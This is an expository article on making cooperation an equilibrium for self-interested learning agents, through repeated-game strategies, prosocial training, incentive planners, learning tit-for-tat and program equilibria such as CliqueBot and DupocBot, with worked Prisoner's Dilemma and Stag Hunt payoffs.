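# Promoting cooperation by adding socially optimal equilibria to what learning agents can choose

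## What it means to add an equilibrium

Game theory is the mathematical study of situations in which each participant's result depends on the others' choices as well as its own. The participants, or agents, may be people, firms or computer programs, and they often reach an outcome that all of them like less than another they could have reached. In *Open Problems in Cooperative AI*, Dafoe, Hughes and colleagues (2020) proposed a field of research on such cases, where agents have a chance to improve their joint welfare but cannot easily take it.

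A self-interested learner is an agent that adjusts its behaviour only to raise its own payoff. A social dilemma is a game in which each agent's own incentives lead to an outcome worse for all than cooperation. Two self-interested learners in a social dilemma usually settle on that worse outcome. *Multi-Agent Learning of Reactive Strategies in Iterated Games* (2026) describes mutual defection as the typical result when each learner keeps making small changes in whichever direction raises its own payoff.

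One way to promote cooperation is to change the agents, by training them to care about the group or by prescribing their actions. Another is to leave them selfish but give them more choices, in the hope that a new choice makes it in their interest to keep cooperating. Researchers have tried to add an equilibrium in this way with policies that react to the other agent, mediators to which an agent can delegate its decision, and contracts that transfer payoff between agents.

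### The Prisoner's Dilemma

The standard small example is the Prisoner's Dilemma. Two agents choose, at the same moment and once only, whether to cooperate or defect.

| | Second agent cooperates | Second agent defects |
|---|---|---|
| **First agent cooperates** | 2, 2 | 0, 3 |
| **First agent defects** | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

The first number in each cell is the first agent's payoff. Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026) use the same payoffs in *CoopEval*, a benchmark of cooperation between language models, and point out that an agent that cooperates gives up 1 point so that the other agent gains 2.

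A policy is a rule that tells an agent what to do in each situation it can distinguish, and the agent's policy space is the set of policies it can choose or learn. *Maintaining cooperation in complex social dilemmas using deep reinforcement learning* (Lerer and Peysakhovich, 2018) defines a policy as a map from states of the game to probabilities over actions. The single-round game has only one situation, so a policy is just a probability of cooperating.

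A Nash equilibrium is a combination of policies from which no agent gains by changing its own policy alone. To find the equilibria of this game, suppose that the other agent cooperates with probability q. Defecting then earns 3q + (1 − q), or 1 + 2q, while cooperating earns 2q. Defecting earns 1 point more whatever q is, so an agent that cooperates with any positive probability could do better by cooperating less, which makes mutual defection the only equilibrium.

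Mutual defection is also a poor equilibrium. Welfare, the sum of the agents' payoffs, is 4 when both cooperate, 3 when one does and 2 when neither does. Mutual cooperation is therefore socially optimal, meaning that it has the highest welfare among the available outcomes. Welfare can also be measured in other ways. *A review of cooperation in multi-agent learning* (Du, Leibo and colleagues, 2023) discusses both the sum and the payoff of the worst-off agent. Both measures rank mutual cooperation first here, but the sum ranks a lone defection (3) above mutual defection (2), while the worst-off agent's payoff ranks mutual defection (1) above a lone defection (0).

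### Enlarging a game

Take a base game, the interaction before anyone adds anything to it. Each agent i has a policy space Πᵢ, and each combination of policies π gives it a payoff uᵢ(π). An enlarged game has policy spaces Πᵢ′ and payoffs uᵢ′ such that:

- every old policy remains, so that Πᵢ′ contains all of Πᵢ, and at least one agent gets something new;
- payoffs among old policies stay as they were, so that uᵢ′(π) = uᵢ(π) whenever every policy in π is an old one.

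An added equilibrium is an equilibrium of the enlarged game in which at least one agent uses a new policy or option.

Under this definition, a combination of old policies that was unstable in the base game remains unstable in every enlargement, because the agent that gained by switching can still make the same switch for the same gain. No enlargement can therefore make unconditional cooperation by both agents stable in the Prisoner's Dilemma. At most, it can add a different policy that leads to the same cooperative behaviour, and the same 2 points each, and from which neither agent gains by switching.

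Giving agents more options doesn't necessarily help either. If two agents can only cooperate, their welfare is 4. Adding "defect" to both policy spaces, with the payoffs in the table, satisfies both conditions of the definition, but the only equilibrium of the enlarged game has a welfare of 2. The Prisoner's Dilemma can therefore be seen as an enlargement with a bad result, so anyone who argues for adding options has to argue for particular ones.

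Changing the payoffs is different from adding policies that agents can choose. *Precision game engineering through reshaping strategic payoffs* (2024) starts from a Prisoner's Dilemma and finds eight ways to change its payoffs so that mutual cooperation becomes an equilibrium and mutual defection stops being one. Adding policies must leave the existing payoffs unchanged, so mutual defection stops being an equilibrium only if some new policy earns more against a defector than defection does, and many new policies don't.

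The literature uses looser terms for much the same thing. Du and colleagues describe "game extensions", mechanisms that agents can use through an expanded action space. Tewolde and colleagues describe "cooperation mechanisms", which must leave agents free to act as they would in the base game and must not bring in payoffs from outside.

### The simplest case: one policy with a memory

Suppose the two agents play the Prisoner's Dilemma repeatedly, and after each round another follows with probability δ, the continuation probability. The expected number of rounds is 1/(1 − δ), which is 5 at δ = 0.8, the value Tewolde and colleagues use in their main experiments.

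The agents start with two policies, "always cooperate" and "always defect". Each payoff is then the single-round payoff times the expected number of rounds: 10 each for mutual cooperation, 5 each for mutual defection, and 15 for a defector and 0 for a cooperator when they meet. Repetition only scales the payoffs, so the game is still a Prisoner's Dilemma.

The agents lack memory. Lerer and Peysakhovich observe that a policy has to keep some record of whether cooperation took place in order to reward cooperation today with cooperation tomorrow. In the two video games they studied, agents that saw only the current screen could not sustain cooperation, because the screen did not show how the partner had behaved earlier. Memory enlarges an agent's policy space by letting it distinguish more situations.

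So add one policy that uses memory: cooperate until the other agent defects, then defect forever. Game theorists call it grim trigger. If both agents adopt it, they cooperate in every round, and each expects

2/(1 − δ).

An agent that switches to "always defect" collects 3 in the first round. From then on it meets defection, at 1 point a round, for an expected δ/(1 − δ) further rounds. Its total is

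3 + δ/(1 − δ).

Staying with grim trigger is at least as good as defecting when 2/(1 − δ) ≥ 3 + δ/(1 − δ). Multiplying by (1 − δ) gives 2 ≥ 3 − 2δ, or δ ≥ 1/2. A defector gains 1 point now and loses 1 point in each later round, so defecting brings no net gain when the expected number of later rounds is at least one.

At δ = 0.8 cooperation brings 10 points and defection brings 3 + 4 = 7. Waiting a few rounds before defecting does not help, because the same comparison recurs from whatever round the agent picks, and nothing beats plain defection against a partner that will defect forever. Here is the whole enlarged game at that continuation probability:

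| | Always cooperate | Always defect | Grim trigger |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Always cooperate** | 10, 10 | 0, 15 | 10, 10 |
| **Always defect** | 15, 0 | 5, 5 | 7, 4 |
| **Grim trigger** | 10, 10 | 4, 7 | 10, 10 |

The bottom right cell is an added equilibrium that is socially optimal. The cells beside it have the same payoffs but are not equilibria, because if one agent always cooperates, the other can switch to "always defect" and get 15.

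The middle cell is still an equilibrium, so enlarging the game has added an equilibrium without removing the original one. Against a partner that always defects, grim trigger earns 4 and "always cooperate" earns 0, both less than the 5 from always defecting. An agent that cooperates in the first round loses a point that it never recovers, even if δ is higher. Tewolde and colleagues note that universal defection remains an equilibrium under all the mechanisms they study, including mediators and contracts.

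### Threats that an agent would carry out

Grim trigger sustains cooperation with a threat that an agent might not carry out. A subgame-perfect equilibrium contains no empty threats, because its strategies form a Nash equilibrium from every point the game could reach, including points the agents never expect to reach.

Grim trigger as worded above narrowly fails this test. Suppose the first agent defects once by accident. The second agent will then defect forever. The first agent's rule depends only on the other's past moves, and the second agent has not defected yet, so the first agent cooperates in the next round and gets 0 before it starts to defect as well. From that round on, it expects 4 points at δ = 0.8, whereas defecting immediately would have earned it 5. Tewolde and colleagues avoid this problem in their proof by using a version in which any defection sets off the trigger, including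 the agent's own. Both agents then defect whatever the other does, and neither has a reason to stop because mutual defection is itself an equilibrium.

Tit-for-tat is a more forgiving strategy, in which an agent cooperates in the first round and then copies the other agent's last move. With δ = 0.8, an agent facing tit-for-tat earns 7 by always defecting, about 8.3 by alternating between defection and cooperation, and 9.4 by defecting once and then making peace. It earns 10 by cooperating throughout, so two agents playing tit-for-tat are in Nash equilibrium, and the threshold is again δ ≥ 1/2. Lerer and Peysakhovich write that they are not in equilibrium, because the best response to tit-for-tat is to always cooperate. But always cooperating also earns 10, the same as playing tit-for-tat, so neither agent gains by switching. Their claim does hold for subgame perfect equilibrium. After a single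 defection, tit-for-tat requires the wronged agent to retaliate, which starts a run of alternating defections worth about 8.3 to that agent, when it could earn 10 by continuing to cooperate.

All this depends on the agents not knowing which round is the last. If they know, both defect in that round, because their choices can't affect any later one. Since defection in the last round is then certain, their choices in the round before can't change what follows either, so they defect there too, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round. *Backward Induction for Repeated Games* (2018) accordingly gives defection in every round as the only subgame-perfect equilibrium of the finitely repeated Prisoner's Dilemma.

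### The folk theorem

Grim trigger can sustain almost any pattern of play, not just cooperation. The general result is the folk theorem, so named because game theorists knew it in the 1950s before anyone had published it. According to the theorem, when a game repeats without a known end, patient agents can sustain in equilibrium any set of average payoffs that is feasible and individually rational. Payoffs are feasible if the agents can produce them on average by mixing the outcomes in the payoff table. They are individually rational if every agent receives at least its minmax payoff, the lowest payoff the others can force on it when it responds as well as it can. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the minmax payoff is 1, because an agent can always defect.

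The first condition is patience, meaning a δ close enough to 1. How close depends on the payoffs that the agents want to sustain. Many authors treat δ as a discount factor, the weight an agent puts on the next round compared with this one, but the algebra is the same. The second condition is that agents observe one another's actions, because they can't respond to a defection that nobody notices. *Test-then-Punish* (2026) restates a version of the theorem that uses grim trigger and assumes perfect monitoring, where everyone sees what everyone else did, and aims to extend it to cases where they don't. The pattern of contacts also matters, and *A Folk Theorem for Indefinitely Repeated Network Games* (2025) investigates which networks of agents support such a theorem.

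Agents do not need unlimited memory. *The Bounds of Algorithmic Collusion; Q-learning, Gradient Learning, and the Folk Theorem* (2024) draws on an earlier proof that agents who recall only a finite number of past rounds can get arbitrarily close to the target payoffs, again for δ near 1. *Emergence of Locally Suboptimal Behavior in Finitely Repeated Games* (2023) surveys results including one that shows sufficiently patient agents can reach any feasible set of payoffs that improves on a single-round equilibrium for all of them. They can do so in subgame-perfect equilibrium, which means without empty threats. Tewolde and colleagues prove a similar statement for repetition, mediators, contracts and one kind of reputation system together, so the simple case above is a fair model for the more elaborate ones.

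The theorem is only limited good news for someone who wants cooperation. It guarantees that patient agents in the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma could play a socially optimal equilibrium, but they could also play many others with lower welfare. The average payoffs per round that the theorem covers form a four-sided region with corners at (1, 1), (1, 2.5), (2, 2) and (2.5, 1), where welfare ranges from 2 to 4.

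Some of these equilibria are unattractive. In one, the agents repeat a cycle of five rounds. Both cooperate in three of them, and in the other two the first agent defects while the second cooperates. The first agent averages 2.4 points a round and the second 1.2. If any departure from the cycle leads to permanent defection, then at δ = 0.95 the second agent does best to keep to the cycle, since 1.2 is still more than the 1 point a round it would get from permanent defection. In another equilibrium at δ = 0.95, both agents defect in nine rounds out of ten and cooperate in the tenth. They average 1.1 each, barely more than the 1 they would get without memory.

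Requiring subgame perfection does not rule out many equilibria. *Blackwell Equilibrium in Repeated Games* (2025) notes that it "puts little restriction" on the actions an equilibrium can specify, given a mild condition on the payoffs. The theorem also provides no way to select one equilibrium, which *Leadership scenarios in prisoner's dilemma game* (2019) considers its weak point. Having so many equilibria becomes a practical problem when agents disagree about which one to play.

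### Stag Hunt, where nothing is missing

In the single-round Prisoner's Dilemma the good equilibrium does not exist. There are other games in which it exists from the start and agents may still fail to choose it. The usual example is Stag Hunt, named after two hunters who can bring down a stag only together, while either can catch a hare alone. Du and colleagues give it these payoffs:

| | Hunt stag (cooperate) | Hunt hare (defect) |
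|---|---|---|
| **Hunt stag (cooperate)** | 4, 4 | 0, 3 |
| **Hunt hare (defect)** | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

If the other hunter goes for the stag, doing the same gives a payoff of 4 rather than 3. If the other goes for the hare, doing the same gives 1 rather than 0. Both matching outcomes are therefore equilibria. Hunting the stag has the higher expected payoff only if a hunter thinks the other is more likely than not to hunt it too.

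Whether Stag Hunt is a social dilemma depends on the definition. Du and colleagues require, besides a preference for mutual cooperation, that the game contain greed (an agent earns more by defecting on a cooperator than by cooperating with it) or fear (an agent earns more by defecting against a defector than by cooperating with it). The Prisoner's Dilemma has both, and Stag Hunt has only fear, which is enough to qualify. Lerer and Peysakhovich define a social dilemma as a game in which no cooperative policies form an equilibrium, which excludes Stag Hunt. Their narrower definition is more useful here because it picks out the games where a cooperative equilibrium is missing and would have to be added. *On the Complexity of Learning to Cooperate with Populations* (2024) makes a similar distinction. In a game with a good and a bad equilibrium, agents that learn to have no regret may reach either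 one, whereas in the Prisoner's Dilemma having no regret rules out mutual cooperation.

Adding grim trigger turns a Prisoner's Dilemma into a Stag Hunt, if we compare only grim trigger and "always defect" in the enlarged game at δ = 0.8. Two agents playing grim trigger get 10 each, two defectors get 5 each, and in a mixed pair the defector gets 7 and the other gets 4. These payoffs have the same order as those of Stag Hunt. Greed is no longer a reason to defect, because defecting against a grim-trigger player yields 7, less than the 10 from playing grim trigger, whereas defecting against an unconditional cooperator yielded 15. Fear is still a reason, because an agent facing a defector gets 5 by defecting and 4 by playing grim trigger.

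An agent does better with grim trigger than with "always defect" if it thinks the chance that the other agent plays grim trigger is above (1 − δ)/δ. This requirement is fairly mild at δ = 0.8, where the threshold is one in four, and at δ = 0.9, where it is one in nine. At δ = 0.5 the threshold reaches certainty, so an agent with any doubt has very little reason to choose an equilibrium that only just meets the condition derived earlier. Self-interested learners do not start with this expectation, and experiments are needed to show whether they acquire it. Capable agents can struggle even in a Stag Hunt, which already has the better equilibrium without any additions. Tewolde and colleagues ran one as a baseline, and two of their six language models, GPT-4o and GPT-5.2, regularly struggled to find that equilibrium.

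## Offering an equilibrium compared with imposing a cooperative solution

Adding grim trigger to the Prisoner's Dilemma gives the agents another option. The table compares this kind of intervention with four others, using the payoffs from the previous section (2 each if both cooperate, 1 each if both defect, and 3 for the defector and 0 for the cooperator if only one defects). An agent's owner is the person or organisation that deploys it.

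| Intervention | What it changes | Who chooses the outcome | If one owner refuses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hard-coding cooperation | The agents' policies | The programmer | The refuser's agent gets 3, the other 0 |
| Training on the group's reward | The agents' objectives | Whoever defines the group's reward | The refuser's agent gets 3 for as long as the other keeps cooperating |
| An outside planner | The payoffs | The planner | The planner fines the refuser's agent anyway |
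| Algorithms that punish departures from a welfare function | The agents' learning algorithms | Whoever picks the welfare function | Both agents end up near mutual defection |
| Enlarging the choice | The policies on offer | The agents | The refuser's agent plays as in the base game |

Hard-coding cooperation is the simplest option. It reduces an agent's policy space to a single policy, and two hard-coded agents are certain to get 2 each. A company that runs both agents may need nothing more. If the agents have separate owners, the owners now face the dilemma themselves, because each does better if only the other's agent is hard-coded.

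Most of the learning experiments below date from 2017 to 2020 and used small networks in small games. They still show how each method works and where it fails, but they provide little evidence about what current systems would do.

### Training agents on the group's reward

A developer can let the agent keep learning but change what it tries to maximise. Peysakhovich and Lerer (2017), in *Prosocial learning agents solve generalized Stag Hunts better than selfish ones*, define a prosocial agent as one that puts weight α on its partner's payoff and 1 − α on its own. In a Prisoner's Dilemma where cooperating loses the agent 1 point and gives its partner 2, a prosocial agent prefers to cooperate when 2α > 1 − α, which simplifies to α > 1/3.

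In the Stag Hunt of the previous section, the threshold also happens to be α = 1/3. Above it, a prosocial agent hunts the stag whatever it expects the other to do. A selfish partner then learns that hunting the stag yields 4 and hunting the hare yields 3, so both reach the better equilibrium. But in the Prisoner's Dilemma, a selfish partner facing the same prosocial agent learns to defect, and the prosocial agent gets 0.

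Peysakhovich and Lerer prove that in a two-agent Stag Hunt, making even one agent prosocial enlarges the set of starting points from which learning reaches the good equilibrium (its basin of attraction). In their simulations of that game, one prosocial agent helped almost as much as two. With five agents, a prosocial agent at the centre of a star-shaped network could lead the others to the good equilibrium, but a single one had little influence when everyone interacted with everyone. In a game where the lowest effort in the group determines its success, the agents coordinated poorly even when all five were prosocial. Peysakhovich and Lerer also warn that a partner may exploit a prosocial agent in a social dilemma.

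Zhang, Li and colleagues (2018) tried to prevent that exploitation in *SA-IGA* by letting the weight adapt. Their agent maximises (1 − w) times its own payoff plus w times the average payoff of all agents. It raises w when it earns more than the average and lowers w when it earns less. In our Prisoner's Dilemma, cooperating lowers the agent's own payoff by 1 and raises the average by 1/2, so the agent favours cooperation only when w/2 > 1 − w, or w > 2/3.

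Mutual cooperation is thus stable only between agents that care a good deal about each other. Zhang and colleagues used a Prisoner's Dilemma with a stronger temptation to defect, where their formula gives a threshold of 0.8, and started both agents at 0.85. The agents learned to cooperate from all 20 random starting policies.

Against a selfish agent, the adaptive agent earns less than the average, so its weight falls and it too ends up defecting. This protects it but ends the cooperation. Zhang and colleagues also ran a public goods game in which three agents decide whether to contribute to a pot that is doubled and shared equally. Three adaptive agents learned to contribute. When one of the three was selfish, the other two eventually stopped contributing as well, so one owner's refusal ended cooperation between the others.

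### A planner that pays and fines

A designer can change the agents' payoffs without changing the agents themselves. In our dilemma, a fine of more than 1 point for defecting is enough to make cooperation the better choice, since a lone defector then gets less than 2 points and an agent facing a defector also does better by cooperating.

Baumann, Graepel and Shawe-Taylor (2018), in *Adaptive Mechanism Design*, built a planner that learns such incentives by itself. It observes two learners and adds a reward or a fine to each one's payoff. These payments affect welfare only indirectly, through the learners' behavior, so ordinary reinforcement learning gives the planner only a weak learning signal. The planner instead predicts each learner's next update and adjusts its payments so that the update raises welfare.

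The learners began with a 25% probability of cooperating and played 4,000 episodes with the planner. Baumann and colleagues then switched the planner off for another 4,000. Besides the Prisoner's Dilemma and Stag Hunt, they used Chicken, in which an agent does best to defect against a cooperator but cooperate with a defector. The table shows the probability of mutual cooperation at the end of each stage, averaged over ten runs.

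| | No planner | With planner | After switching it off |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Prisoner's Dilemma** | 0.004% | 98.7% | 0.48% |
| **Chicken** | 3.7% | 99.0% | 53.8% |
| **Stag Hunt** | 0.004% | 99.1% | 99.6% |

Cooperation continued after the planner was removed in Stag Hunt, where it is already an equilibrium. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the learners went back to defecting. In Chicken, the results varied a lot between runs, as one or both agents drifted back to defection.

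In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the planner first rewarded cooperation, then switched to fining defection, which costs less once defection is rare. Its payments fell towards zero, but the agents were still responding to the fines they would have received for defecting, so low payments did not mean the planner could be removed.

The planner also needed good information. When it had to estimate the value of policies from observed play, mutual cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma fell to 61.3%, and the average payment per round rose from 0.77 to 3.31. When it could only move payoff between the agents without changing the total, cooperation was 91.4% in the Prisoner's Dilemma and 69.2% in Stag Hunt, though the Stag Hunt runs varied widely.

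A planner of this kind has to apply its fines to every agent. An owner who could exempt an agent from them would get a payoff of 3 against a cooperator that was still subject to them. *Cooperative Artificial Intelligence* (Baumann, 2022) gives the police and the judicial system as human examples of changing a social dilemma's structure, and people can't opt out of either.

### Agents that punish for themselves

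Owners don't need a planner if their agents punish each other. The agents then need a welfare function, policies that maximise it, a way to detect when an agent departs from those policies, and a policy for punishing that agent.

Lerer and Peysakhovich built such an agent, which they call approximate Markov tit-for-tat, for games where cooperating takes a long sequence of moves. Before it meets its partner, the agent trains against a copy of itself under two reward schemes. Rewarding both copies with the sum of their payoffs produces a cooperative policy, and rewarding each with its own payoff produces a defecting one.

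The agent starts play with the cooperative policy. After each move by its partner, it estimates how much the partner gained compared with making the cooperative move, and adds this to a running total. Once the total passes a threshold, the agent defects for k turns and then returns to cooperation. It picks k so that the partner loses more than it gained.

In our repeated dilemma with δ = 0.8, the partner gains 1 point from a single defection. One round of mutual defection lowers its expected payoff by 0.8 points, which is too little to deter the defection, but two rounds lower it by 0.8 + 0.64 = 1.44, which is enough. Lerer and Peysakhovich prove that cooperating is the partner's best response if the value to it of permanent cooperation exceeds that of permanent defection by at least the largest possible gain from one deviation, divided by δ. Here that means 1/(1 − δ) > 1/δ, or δ > 1/2. This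 is the same threshold as for grim trigger, but the punishment is much milder.

The agent measures gains in payoff rather than comparing the partner's moves with a fixed sequence, so it doesn't punish a partner that reaches the same cooperative result by an unusual route. But the proof assumes that all cooperative policies are compatible and divide the total payoff in the same way. When that assumption fails, someone has to choose a particular way of cooperating, which Lerer and Peysakhovich call a "focal point", and build it into the training.

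### Learning equilibrium

Approximate Markov tit-for-tat finishes training before the game begins. *Towards Cooperative Learning Equilibrium in Reinforcement Learning* (Clifton and Riché, 2020) instead considers agents that are still learning while they interact, in an environment their owners don't know in advance. The owners' decision is therefore which learning algorithm to deploy.

They describe this decision as a game of its own. Agents choose actions in the base game, while in the learning game each owner submits a learning algorithm, a rule that turns the history so far into the policy to use next. Each owner's payoff is the average that its agent earns in the long run. A learning equilibrium is a pair of algorithms such that neither owner could gain by submitting a different one. Brafman and Tennenholtz introduced the concept in 2003.

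Two algorithms that always learn to maximise the sum of payoffs reach mutual cooperation in our dilemma, with 2 points each. They are not a learning equilibrium, because an owner who swapped in a selfish learner would get 3. Two learners that converge on an equilibrium of the base game are not necessarily a learning equilibrium either, since an owner might still have done better with another algorithm.

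Clifton and Riché's solution is to divide time into blocks. In each block, an agent first estimates a policy and then plays it. If the other agent cooperated throughout the previous block, the agent uses a policy that maximises the welfare function. Otherwise, it uses a punishment policy. They prove that two such algorithms form a learning equilibrium and converge to a policy pair that is at least locally optimal for the welfare function.

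The theorem has demanding conditions. Each agent must be able to verify whether the other is following the cooperative algorithm. Long-run averages must also not depend on where play started, which rules out settings where agents can make irreversible mistakes. Clifton and Riché consider this second condition perhaps the most important obstacle to applying their framework to real agents.

The length of the punishment also matters more than the proof allows for, because the proof appears to leave out what a defector earns before its punishment starts. Suppose blocks are about equally long and an agent defects throughout a cooperative block. It earns 3 a round there and 1 a round in the punishment block that follows, an average of 2, so it gains nothing over cooperating. If the lone defector's payoff were 3.5, the average would be 2.25 and the agent would do better by defecting. Punishments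 that outweigh the gain from defecting, as in approximate Markov tit-for-tat, would fix this.

### Learning tit-for-tat, step by step

In their experiments, Clifton and Riché dropped the assumption that agents can verify each other's algorithms. Their agent, which they call learning tit-for-tat, sees only the other agent's actions and has to infer whether a cooperative learner produced them.

1. The agent trains a cooperative policy, using the sum of both agents' rewards.
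2. It trains a separate punishment policy, using the negative of the other agent's reward.
3. It keeps two running estimates of the other agent's policy. One assumes that the other is a cooperative learner and works out how such a learner would have changed its policy over time. The other is simply whatever policy best fits the actions observed.
4. It tests for defection. It draws 20 of the last 200 observations at random, with repeats allowed, and calculates how much more probable the cooperative estimate makes them than the best-fitting one does. It does this 50 times and takes the 95th percentile of the results. If that figure is below zero on average over the last 20 steps, then even the samples kindest to the other agent count against it, and the agent concludes that the other is defecting.
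5. It punishes for a limited time, one episode in the Prisoner's Dilemma, and then goes back to cooperating.

Their iterated Prisoner's Dilemma subtracts 3 from each payoff used here and adds a little random noise. Over ten runs, two learning tit-for-tat agents converged to mutual cooperation. When a learning tit-for-tat agent played against a naive learner, which pursues only its own reward, both ended up defecting.

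They also used the Coin Game, in which a red and a blue player move around a grid collecting coins. A player gets 1 point for taking any coin, but if the coin is the other player's colour, the other player loses 2 points. Two learning tit-for-tat agents learned to collect only coins of their own colour, while two naive learners did not learn to cooperate. When one of each played together, the naive learner ended up earning less than it would have against another naive learner, and the learning tit-for-tat agent's payoffs were very low.

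The punishment is meant to influence the owner, who can foresee that a naive learner will do badly and may deploy something else. It did not teach the naive learner to cooperate. If the owner has already deployed a naive learner, or doesn't foresee that it will do badly, both sides end up worse off.

Clifton and Riché needed a fair amount of tuning to get these results. The test for defection became unstable if an agent was too confident in its estimate of the other's policy. In the Coin Game, two equally good paths can lead to the same coin, and an agent that expected one path could mistake the other for defection. Clifton and Riché kept the policies somewhat random to avoid this. As a different remedy for all-or-nothing judgements, Baumann suggested an agent that estimates how cooperative its partner is and roughly matches it.

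Algorithms like learning tit-for-tat partly offer an equilibrium and partly impose a solution. Owners deploy learning tit-for-tat out of self-interest, and if they are free to choose it, mutual cooperation is an added equilibrium of the learning game. But the algorithm's welfare function is fixed. Clifton and Riché would ideally have the owners agree on one before deployment, which would also largely settle which equilibrium to play. Agents with different welfare functions might each punish the other for doing what the other considers fair.

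### Testing for imposition

Tewolde and colleagues require a cooperation mechanism to leave agents free to act as they could in the base game and to add no payoffs from outside. These two conditions can be used to test whether an intervention imposes cooperation.

Hard-coding cooperation does not count as offering an equilibrium, because the agent can no longer defect. Neither does using a planner that gives agents rewards, because it brings in utility from outside the game. Training on the group's reward is harder to classify, since it changes the players but not the game. Tewolde and colleagues treat it as a different kind of approach from their own, which is meant to work even for agents that care only about themselves.

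A planner that only hands out fines meets both conditions if we read them literally, because agents are still free to defect and a fine creates no utility. But this planner plainly imposes an outcome. The definition of an enlarged game excludes it, because a fine changes the payoffs when both agents defect. So it makes sense to read the freedom to act as in the base game to mean that agents also get the base game's payoffs when they all act that way.

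Learning tit-for-tat passes even on this stricter reading, provided owners choose it freely, because two owners who both prefer naive learners get exactly what they would have got without it. But an agent that refuses the new option can still be hurt when another agent takes it, as the naive learner's losses in the Coin Game show. In the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma the harm is limited, because an agent that always defects gets at least 1 a round whatever the other does. Other games may have no such minimum once someone adds new ways to punish.

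### When to offer and when to impose

The main argument for enlargement is that it does not depend on goodwill. Tewolde and colleagues object to prosocial prompts and training because they rely on ethically aligned users or model providers. An owner who cares only about profit has a reason to remove prosocial training from an agent that faces the Prisoner's Dilemma, because the agent earns more without it. But the owner has no such reason to remove grim trigger from an agent whose partner also uses it, at least when δ is high enough.

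Enlargement also leaves more room for different ideas of fairness. Suppose that the first agent got 5 from defecting on a cooperator, while all other payoffs stayed the same. The highest total would then be 5, with the first agent defecting and the second cooperating and getting 0. Two agents trained on the sum of payoffs would learn to play this way. Selfish agents would not settle on this outcome, since the second can always get 1 by defecting. A designer could avoid this outcome by maximising the worst-off agent's payoff instead, but would still be deciding what is fair. With enlargement, the agents have to work that out themselves, and they may fail to.

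Imposing a cooperative solution works without the agents having to choose the right equilibrium. Selfish learners offered grim trigger may still settle on mutual defection, whereas Baumann and colleagues' planner got learners that mostly defected to cooperate almost all the time. If one organisation controls all the agents or has the authority to fine them, the advantages of enlargement matter little compared with certainty. Among organisations that don't trust each other, imposing cooperation requires an authority they all accept, so enlargement looks better despite its uncertainty.

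The two approaches can also work together. Grim trigger gives the Prisoner's Dilemma the structure of a Stag Hunt, where cooperation continued after the planner was removed. A temporary planner might therefore guide selfish agents to an added equilibrium and then withdraw. Baumann and colleagues didn't test this, but they suggested that a future planner could give agents better ways to punish defectors or reward cooperators.

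One could object to that suggestion that a designer who decides which policies exist is also prescribing the outcome. This is partly true. For example, a designer could add only the five-round cycle from the previous section, in which the first agent averages 2.4 points a round and the second 1.2. The second agent could refuse, but its only alternative would be mutual defection, at 1 point a round. A designer who offers only one new option therefore has much of a planner's power.

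However, someone always decides which policies are available. A developer who gives agents no memory rules out every policy that rewards past cooperation, and so makes defection likely without appearing to prescribe anything. The base game is therefore no more neutral than the enlarged one. The important question is how much choice the designer leaves the agents, which depends on how many different ways of cooperating they can pick from and what they get if they refuse them all. Designers can also let agents help decide which options exist, as Tewolde and colleagues did by having agents propose mediators and contracts and vote on them.

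## Policies that depend on the other agent's policy

Grim trigger, tit-for-tat and learning tit-for-tat respond to a defection after it has happened, so they work only if the agents meet again, which doesn't happen in a single-round Prisoner's Dilemma. Cooperation can still be in an agent's interest there if each agent knows something about the other's policy before they act. Each agent can then base its choice on the other's policy without first observing its actions.

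### Cooperating with an identical program

Moshe Tennenholtz proposed the standard model of this situation in 2004. Each owner submits a program, each program receives the other's source code as input, and each then picks an action for the single round. A program equilibrium is a pair of programs such that neither owner gains by submitting a different one. Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues (2026), in *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory*, use the name CliqueBot for Tennenholtz's example, which follows one rule:

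> If the other program's code is identical to this program's code, cooperate. Otherwise, defect.

Programs that always cooperate or always defect ignore their input, so they stand for the two policies of the base game. Adding CliqueBot gives this enlarged game:

| | Always cooperate | Always defect | CliqueBot |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Always cooperate** | 2, 2 | 0, 3 | 0, 3 |
| **Always defect** | 3, 0 | 1, 1 | 1, 1 |
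| **CliqueBot** | 3, 0 | 1, 1 | 2, 2 |

Two copies of CliqueBot cooperate and get 2 each. If one owner submits "always defect" instead, the other owner's CliqueBot receives code that differs from its own and defects, so the deviating owner gets 1. An owner who deviates to "always cooperate" gets 0. No other program earns more than 1, because CliqueBot defects against any code but its own, and 1 is the highest payoff against defection. Mutual cooperation is therefore an added equilibrium, and it doesn't require repeated play or patient players.

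CliqueBot is also less risky than grim trigger, which loses a point in the first round against a defector. CliqueBot earns the same as "always defect" against either of the old programs and 1 point more against itself, so an owner choosing among these three programs loses nothing by submitting it. But mutual "always defect" remains an equilibrium, because an owner who switches to CliqueBot while the other doesn't still gets 1.

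Requiring identical code makes this approach brittle. If one programmer renames a variable, the two programs defect against each other even though they follow the same rule. If each owner picks at random from ten equally good versions, the programs match one time in ten, so each owner expects 1.1 points, barely more than from mutual defection. Owners can avoid this only by agreeing on the exact text in advance. *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (Lin, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) lists this brittleness among the main practical obstacles to program equilibrium.

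### Proofs and simulations

A program can try to prove how the other program will behave, rather than comparing text. FairBot, which Bárász and colleagues described in 2014, cooperates if and only if it can prove that the other program cooperates with it. Critch, Dennis and Russell (2022) studied a version with limited resources, DupocBot ("defect unless proof of cooperation"). It searches all proofs up to length k and cooperates only if one shows that the other program will cooperate with it.

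When two copies of DupocBot play each other, each cooperates only if it can first prove that the other does. A theorem of logic resolves this apparent circularity. Let P be the statement that DupocBot cooperates with its copy.

1. If P has a proof of length k or less, DupocBot finds it and cooperates, which makes P true.
2. The proof system can itself establish step 1, so it proves that P is true if P has such a proof.
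3. By Löb's theorem, a result from 1955, a system that can prove this about a statement can also prove the statement.
4. P therefore has a proof. If k is large enough, both copies find it and both cooperate.

No program can exploit DupocBot, because DupocBot cooperates only after proving that the other program will cooperate, and a sound proof system proves only true statements. An owner facing DupocBot therefore can't get the 3 points for defecting alone, and can get at most 2. Both owners choosing DupocBot is a program equilibrium. DupocBot can also cooperate with programs whose code looks nothing like its own.

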